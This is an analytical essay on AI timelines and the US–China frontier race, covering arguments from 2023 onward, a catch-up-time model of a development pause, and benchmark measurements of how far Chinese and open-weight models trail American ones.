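# Longer AI timelines, shrinking leads and the race between rivals

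## The argument and the terms it depends on

An AI timeline is the time that remains until AI can do the work of top human experts, including AI research. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable systems at any given time (the frontier), and Chinese developers follow behind. Researchers who fear that such systems could escape human control mostly favour longer timelines, because extra years leave time to improve the still imperfect methods for making very capable systems behave as their developers intend. Others in the field argue that extra years also help the leader's competitors, so the later very powerful AI arrives, the more dangerous its arrival will be.

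Their argument has four links:

1. More time passes before expert-level AI arrives.
2. Rivals draw closer to the leader, and their number grows.
3. The leader's margin over them shrinks.
4. Developers do less safety work before someone builds dangerous systems, because a leader that stops to test and repair its models may lose first place while it does so.

The counterargument starts from the same extra years:

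1. More time passes.
2. Diplomatic talks mature, and so do the tools of verification, the means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others comply.
3. Rivals agree on limits, and a developer no longer needs a wide margin in order to be careful.

Both processes can happen at once, and either can stop partway. A leader with a comfortable margin may use it to sell more products, in which case losing the margin reduces safety only a little. Two governments may talk for a decade without signing an agreement.

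Current policy writing draws on both lines of thought. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in a 2026 essay with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies hold a large advantage in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) and should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended in the same year that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Its proposals, as summarised in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also include extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. On that view, a lead and an agreement support each other, at least while the lead lasts.

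### The 2023 debate

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published in early 2023. Altman sorted possible futures by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) arrives soon or late, and whether the takeoff, the rise from the first AGI to far more capable successors, is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. The essay favored early AGI because shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and probably leave less of a compute overhang, which is computing power that developers could put into training but have not yet used. Capability can jump once somebody does use it.

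Two writers with no ties to OpenAI then tried to make this case as strongly as they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They conceded that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but doubted that anyone could get it, because the number of frontier companies grows as profits rise, entry gets cheaper, followers catch up and staff leave to found new companies. In 2023 the frontier companies were all Western, and the writers expected coordination with Chinese companies to be harder for cultural and security reasons. Most of the companies then in front also acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic. Later entrants might not, although a footnote allows that awareness of the danger could spread and make them more careful.

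A slow takeoff could be safer and still not be worth the years that a short timeline gives up. The writers answered that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and legislators, who tend to act on what they can already see, have something to act on. A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology and companies can do little more than bring the start forward. If so, a company that hurries loses months before takeoff and may not gain any during it.

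A second post from 2023, *Are short timelines actually bad?*, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate on AI safety. It lists four reasons to speed up. The first is that China might have been a bigger player if the boom in language models had come ten years later, and global coordination is much harder than coordination within one country. Faster progress early on might also use up an overhang before it grows. It could keep the lead with companies that the author considered unusually respectful of safety, and those companies might set a public standard of caution for others to meet.

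The post also gives reasons to slow down. Some safety research, such as the study of how small models work internally, doesn't need powerful systems. This research builds on earlier results, so adding researchers cannot replace the years it takes. The models of 2023 were already good enough for experiments on deception. The field of technical AI safety, then growing by about 28% a year by one estimate the author cites, needed time to train people. The author would have slowed progress in 2023 but was less sure about stopping it for five years, and tentatively agreed with Altman about which combination was safest.

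One reply to the post matters more than any item on either list because it attaches specific lengths of time to the argument. The commenter thought China's chance to catch up mattered a lot if the alternative was a 30-year timeline, but much less if it was 10 years. In 30 years a country can train a generation of researchers and build a chip industry, while a lead of several years could well last through 10. Another comment in the thread put the American lead over China at several years. The first commenter's point about 10 years depends on a lead of about that size, but later measurements of how far Chinese developers trail do not support that figure. The thread also did not settle whether better governance or stiffer competition matters more when timelines lengthen.

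### Three timelines compared

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, contains both arguments. It compares three worlds, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

On the 2027 path, one of the current front-runners in the United States very likely reaches AGI first. The world looks much as it does today, with no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI and no major government investment in safety research. On the 2035 path, an American developer probably still comes first, but there is a substantial possibility that China leads, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. On the 2045 path, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Two contributors, identified in the note as Mia and Will, gave rough probabilities. Will gave the United States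 a 95% chance of beating China to AGI on the 2027 path, 80% on the 2035 path and 50% on the 2045 path. Mia put China's chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a dominance that no other country can contest, at 10%, 30% and 50% on the same three paths.

These are the first two steps of the argument for haste. But Forethought also concludes that the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is probably lower on longer timelines, because more money and researchers go into preventing it, society knows more when the critical period begins, and takeoff is likely to be slower. A slow takeoff also leaves more time to set up treaties, which Mia lists among the factors that reduce the risk of war. The main counterargument is that today's models, which learn from human text, may be unusually easy to make safe, and the decisive systems are more likely to be of this kind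 if timelines are short.

China's rise therefore enters these estimates at a different point than in the four-link chain. Forethought counts the harm as a change in who controls the future if AI takeover is avoided, and does not treat a closer race as a main reason for neglected safety work. It rates a future without AI takeover as worth 55 to 90% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence in the later world. It also rates the 2035 future 30 to 50% above the 2027 one, where a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. The direction of the China effect is clearer than its size, and Mia and Will warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could reverse the ranking.

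### Lead, capability gap and catch-up time

The word "margin" in the third link can mean three different quantities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes them. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower at one moment, on some scale of capability. The lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up.

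Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability scale and the follower 70. The gap is 30 points. If both have been gaining 5 points a month, the leader passed 70 six months ago, and its lead is six months. Suppose also that the follower makes only 1 of its 5 monthly points through its own research and owes the other 4 to diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through publications, staff moves, copying or theft. Now the leader halts. At 5 points a month the follower would draw level in six months, but there is less and less left to copy. In Gan's model diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here 4 points out of 30, or about 13%. Once the gap has fallen to 15 points, diffusion supplies 2 points a month instead of 4. With *a* for the follower's own research speed, *G* for the gap at the moment of the halt and *δ* for the monthly diffusion share, catch-up time is

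T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

which comes to about 12 months in this example. The halted leader has twice as long as its lead suggests.

These round numbers match the middle of Gan's scenario, which takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share Gan calculates from the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measures. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lead. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and has as much compute as the leader has a catch-up time of only 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research and has more compute for it than the leader had at the same stage.

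The lead in months and the gap in capability can also change differently. Gan assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so that full-speed progress from the first automated programmer to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months. A three-month lead therefore covers half the scale at the end of the period but very little of it at the beginning. A lead that shrinks from eight months to four does not by itself show that the follower is closer in ability.

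### Why a timeline is long

A timeline can be long because the problem is hard, so that developers need many years even at full speed, or because developers hold back. The four-link argument is mainly about the first case, in which everyone gets extra years that nobody chose and no agreement covers. In the second case, a leader that slows down alone uses its lead to do safety work, knowing that its rival will get closer. If all the leading developers slow down together, the last link of the counterargument already holds. The worry about compute overhang applies mostly when developers hold back, since unused chips pile up during a halt in training.

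Difficulty alone does not shrink the lead, however. In Gan's simplest model, with constant speeds, the gap settles where the leader's pace equals the follower's own research plus what diffusion brings in. Applying that rule to the example, with the diffusion share fixed at 13%, gives these results:

| Case | Leader's pace (points a month) | Follower's own research (points a month) | Gap (points) | Lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
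|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Problem twice as hard for both | 2.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Follower's own research doubles | 5 | 2 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Leader alone halves its pace | 2.5 | 1 | 11.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

If the problem is twice as hard for everyone, the gap in points halves, but the lead and the catch-up time, both measured in months, stay the same. The leader loses months only if the follower's research grows relative to the leader's or know-how spreads faster, so longer timelines endanger the lead only if they bring one of those changes. When they do, catch-up time falls by more than the lead does, so a modest loss of lead can come with a much larger loss of time in which the leader could pause.

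The meaning of "longer timelines" has changed since 2023. Helen Toner, in the first post of a new Substack, recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged it likely that in 2027 an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By comparison, a timeline that ends in the early 2030s is long, and Forethought's 2035 is very long.

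The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who accepts it should expect a longer timeline to come mainly from restraint, which Lifland and colleagues call for, ideally as an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The argument that a hard problem gives rivals time to catch up applies if the forecasters have underestimated the difficulty. Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly all groups except company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred. Early arrival would not secure the leader's margin either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained such a system in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

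## How far behind the leaders their rivals have been since 2023

The case for haste assumes that a leader's margin shrinks over time. Developers and outside testers score AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks, and nearly four years of these scores provide evidence on whether leads do shrink. At different times since 2023, the best Chinese models have been 14 months, four months and about two months behind the best American ones. This variation is due partly to real catching up and partly to the choice of test.

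### From test scores to months

Because a single benchmark goes out of date quickly, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averages scores on groups of tests, scaled so that the best result on each is 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7. By December 2024, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, but OpenAI had by then previewed o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers.

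Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this problem by merging scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from exam design. It treats models as students and benchmarks as exams of unknown difficulty. As the analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each model has one ability *A*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

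score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Epoch chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. A model can therefore get an index value without sitting every test, and a good result on a hard test counts for more than the same result on an easy one. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

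To turn points into months, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead of it. The lag is the time since that date. The longest lag was 14 months, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The shortest was four months and the average was seven. Every model at the frontier in this period, which runs to December 2025, came from the United States.

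By this measure, the lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. It was still growing when the series ended, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. By mid-December the lag had reached eight months.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, while the leading American companies keep their models closed and sell access. Comparisons of open and closed models are more common than comparisons of Chinese and American ones, and can serve as a rough substitute for them.

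In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or seven index points. The gap closed completely in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The three-month lag for open models is less than half the seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Part of the difference comes from American open models such as Llama, which were ahead of the Chinese ones until mid-2024. Much of the rest may come from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For its next estimate, covering January to May 2026, Epoch redrew its benchmark data at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if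 the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This gave a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave a lag of six months.

The increase from three months to four does not show that the gap is growing, because the earlier estimate's interval includes four months and the two averages cover periods of very different lengths.

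The lag is somewhat longer in cyber skills. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also records a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models from 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests the gap is narrowing.

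### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of test

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier ranged from two to eight months. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the lag at roughly three to six months. CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, noted that the scores DeepSeek had chosen to publish made V4 look about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. UK AISI found a five-month lag on 70 narrow cyber tasks.

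CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Test material | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | CAISI's selection from a training site | 71% | 32% |
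| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | mostly non-public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | non-public | 78% | 44% |

V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the familiar public tests but trails by more than 30 on the others. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a combined score of 1260 and V4 a score of 800. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times V4's.

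Some readers may suspect bias when an American agency tests a Chinese model, and CAISI itself built two of the six benchmarks in the table. But it settled on its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, but did not say the gap was growing. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that it may be, and saw no sign in V4 that Chinese companies were gaining ground.

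### The dispute over Kimi K3

Three months later, another Chinese company drew the opposite headlines. On 16 July 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. In May, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had still placed China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought K3 had overturned the conventional belief that China lagged by six to eight months.

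scaling01 worked through the numbers in the days after the announcement. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, made up 24 of the 35. None tested cyber skills or the handling of very long texts, and there was no demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch runs, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

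On the popular index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3's score fell between those of American models released 1.2 and 1.6 months before it. The same comparison gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, using a preliminary value that scaling01 calculated. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Moonshot's published results also favoured. Its index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, as scaling01 says, but the Epoch figure is better evidence of general ability.

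Security tests supported the longer estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for the previous best open model. But it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest American models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack and the American leaders to step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer could get.

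### What the measurements leave out

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training on it, or on similar material, without improving the model as much elsewhere. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, measures this effect using eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually every 5%, and counts the months from when the first closed model crosses each one to when the first open model does. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

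Part of the difference may be an artefact. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised closed models' scores. Still, the private tests agree with CAISI's result. According to the analysis, the lag on real work is probably longer than on any benchmark, since the big closed developers see more of how customers use their models, but it has no data on this.

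Index comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a lag counted from public releases leaves out the time before a model reaches the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and it launched in a restricted programme on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller relative of it, reached the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after the February date. Chinese companies also use models before releasing them, but scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety first, which could add another month to the real lead.

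Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Counting from the release of the weights instead of the announcement adds 11 days to the lag, a large difference when the disputed figure is six weeks.

All the lags above are backward-looking, as the lead is by definition. A forward-looking measure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. By extending the Chinese trend on Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag. Of these measurements, it comes closest to catch-up time, though Gan's model suggests that an actual halt could last longer.

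### When a steady lag hides a growing gap

The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when models are improving faster. The evaluator METR rates models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models' horizon is therefore 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, the best open one has a horizon of about 7 hours.

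Suppose that the lag stays at 4.4 months while progress speeds up for everyone:

| Closed models' horizon doubles every | Ratio of closed to open horizon | Open model's horizon when the closed one reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 5.6 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 2.6 hours |

A follower whose lag in months stays constant can thus fall far behind in what its models can do. scaling01 puts the doubling time for recent software tasks at about four months, as in the middle row. The gap in hours grows even without acceleration. At a constant ratio of 1.74, a leader at 12 hours is 5 hours ahead of its follower, and a leader at 100 hours is 43 hours ahead.

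Epoch's index does not show this acceleration between its two estimates for open models. The earlier estimate put the gap at 3.5 months and seven points, and the later one at four months and eight points. Both work out at two points a month.

Scores in percent can make a gap look smaller than it is. A score cannot go above 100%, so percentage gaps shrink as a test gets easier for everyone. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 was three percentage points on competition maths but 34 on PortBench.

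### Gaps among American companies

An American leader that slows down has to worry first about its closest rival, which is usually another American company. The table uses the scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. The last column shows how much later each model was released than the first model from any company to reach its score.

| Company | Best model by late May 2026 | Index | Points behind | Lag at release |
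|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | led |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | led |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 2 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 5 months |

The four American companies were within about four points of one another, and Moonshot was nearly eight behind the leader. The estimates are uncertain enough that the 90% ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. The order at the top also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic would have been first if Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, had been included.

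In spring 2026, a leading American company that paused for two or three months could expect an American rival to catch up well before a Chinese one. This general pattern is more reliable than the exact order of the companies.

However, the national gap is between a few American companies and everyone else, including other American companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out on 1 December 2026, on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release on 4 November.

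### Parity, a steady lag or neither

By 3 December, according to Raschka, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. It had 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. A month without a new release had added 29 days, almost half as much again as the original figure. Any single reading of the lag therefore says little about its direction, and neither do two readings from different tests. Repeated measurements by one method are more useful:

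| Method | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open against closed, general ability | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | slightly wider |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (2026 models) | narrower |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public and private tests | smallest in January 2025 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private (2026) | wider |
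| Raschka, lag when the weights came out | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | narrower |

The gap has widened in two of the four series and narrowed in the other two. Extrapolations disagree too. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index. Mozilla's fit has the horizon of open models doubling every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed ones in about 11 months. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could instead fall up to nine months behind in the near future, under tighter export controls and a crackdown on training from American models' outputs.

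There has been one large, undisputed fall in the lag between the leaders and their rivals. Rivals took 14 months to pass GPT-4, but only about four months separated OpenAI's preview of o1 from the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Since then the lag has varied between about two and ten months, depending on the date and the test, with no lasting trend. The premise that leads shrink over time fits the first two years but not the nearly two years since. The whole record is also short compared with the 10 and 30 years that people debated in 2023.

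The number of rivals has changed more clearly than their distance from the leaders. In November 2025 CAISI described a growing number of Chinese companies that could build models among the best in China. By spring 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another on Epoch's index.

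## Why rivals catch up as the years pass, and what holds them back

A follower gains ground through its own research and through advances that spread from the leader. Extra years can strengthen either one, and the balance between them determines how long a leader could stop without losing its lead.

### The catch-up formula

Gan derives the formula for catch-up time from one equation. Once the leader halts, the capability gap *G* changes at the rate

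dG/dt = −(a + δG),

where *a* is the follower's own research speed and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Adding the constant a/δ to the gap makes the equation easy to solve, because the sum shrinks by the same percentage every month:

G(t) + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt),

where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) equals 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

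T* = (1/δ) · ln(1 + u), with u = δG₀/a.

The ratio *u* compares the follower's two sources of progress at the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower gets four points from the leader for every point it finds on its own.

To turn a lead into a catch-up time, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both were then moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so the lead was L = G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

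T*/L = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u,

which depends on *u* alone. For a six-month lead to give twelve months of catch-up time, the right-hand side has to equal 2, and that takes a *u* of about 3.9 (4.9 × ln 4.9 is 7.8, and 7.8 / 3.9 is 2). Diffusion then supplies 3.9 of every 4.9 points, or 80%, and closes 13.3% of the gap each month. If *u* is 1, the ratio is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, and the same six-month lead gives only 8.3 months.

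| *u* | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time with a six-month lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 8.3 |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12.0 |
| 15.8 | 94% | 18.0 |

A leader has the most time to spare against a follower that mostly copies it, but nobody has measured *u*. With catch-up time held at twelve months, the implied diffusion share falls from 94% to 58% as the assumed lead rises from four to eight months. Gan states that the inputs are illustrative, so the results are too.

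The 4.4-month catch-up time for a follower with as much compute as the leader comes from a second version of the model, which lets progress accelerate. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, and that better models make research faster. For the 4.4-month case, Gan removes diffusion and keeps the six-month lag. With half the leader's compute, the same follower would need six months.

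Gan also tests which obstacles delay the follower most, starting from a twelve-month lag. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on hardware, adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better security around the leader's methods, adds 2.9 months.

### What followers take from the leader

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how "compute-poor" developers stay close to rivals that have about ten times their compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) together. The essay considers three ways to make up the difference: copying the leader's methods, training on the leader's outputs, and inventing better methods, which is the only one that could take a follower past the leader.

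Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months. Much of what helps followers is knowing that an approach works. But they still have to find out which details matter and then train a model, which may take three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy the leaders' results. Leaders also read their followers' papers, and followers publish more than leaders do.

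Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably helps more. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens (words or fragments of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The benefit depends on the size of the model being trained. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and one with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other tasks. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold compute gap.

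On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better, since a developer that cuts the compute for one part of the work several-fold still needs compute for its experiments and for training by trial and error.

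The leader can also prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself or to chosen customers, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos Preview in a restricted programme. So there is no reason to expect distillation to become more useful every year. While followers can still distil the leader's models, doing so keeps them a steady distance behind.

Talent moves more slowly, and the evidence on who has more of it conflicts. Epoch AI notes that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. It suspects that the companies with the most compute have the best people. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, says that China matches or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and electricity,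 and that the American advantage comes from computing power. Either way, pay gaps can change within a few years, and a country can train a new generation of researchers in 10 or 20.

Unlike the other ways of catching up, stealing the parameters of the leader's best model lets a rival draw level at once, however slow its own research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US cannot rely on its lead until its leading companies can keep out a foreign state, which they are not on course to do without help. Extra years give the companies time to improve their security but also give spies more attempts, so the effect of time depends on whether the companies make those improvements. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model and develop its successor.

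### Chips made in China

Epoch AI has compared the plans of Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, with those of Nvidia, the American market leader. It measures both in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Under these plans, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

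The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Factories for the processors are a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that works with Huawei, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, when Huawei's chips needed at most 20,000, and would be able to process 80,000 a month in 2027.

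| Year | Assumption about memory | Huawei's output (millions of H100s) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | all sources, including stockpiles and smuggling | 0.88 | under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 | about 1% |
| 2028 | ten times as much smuggled as made in China | about 11 | about 11% |
| 2030 | very fast growth in Chinese production | 12–18 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

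Huawei is catching up with Nvidia faster in memory supply than in chips. Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory falls from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Chinese production for Huawei. Over the same two years, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3 times to 9, because Nvidia has access to denser manufacturing. American controls keep China from getting the machines that print the densest circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese equivalents before 2030. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until then, in both chip performance and the computing power it produces.

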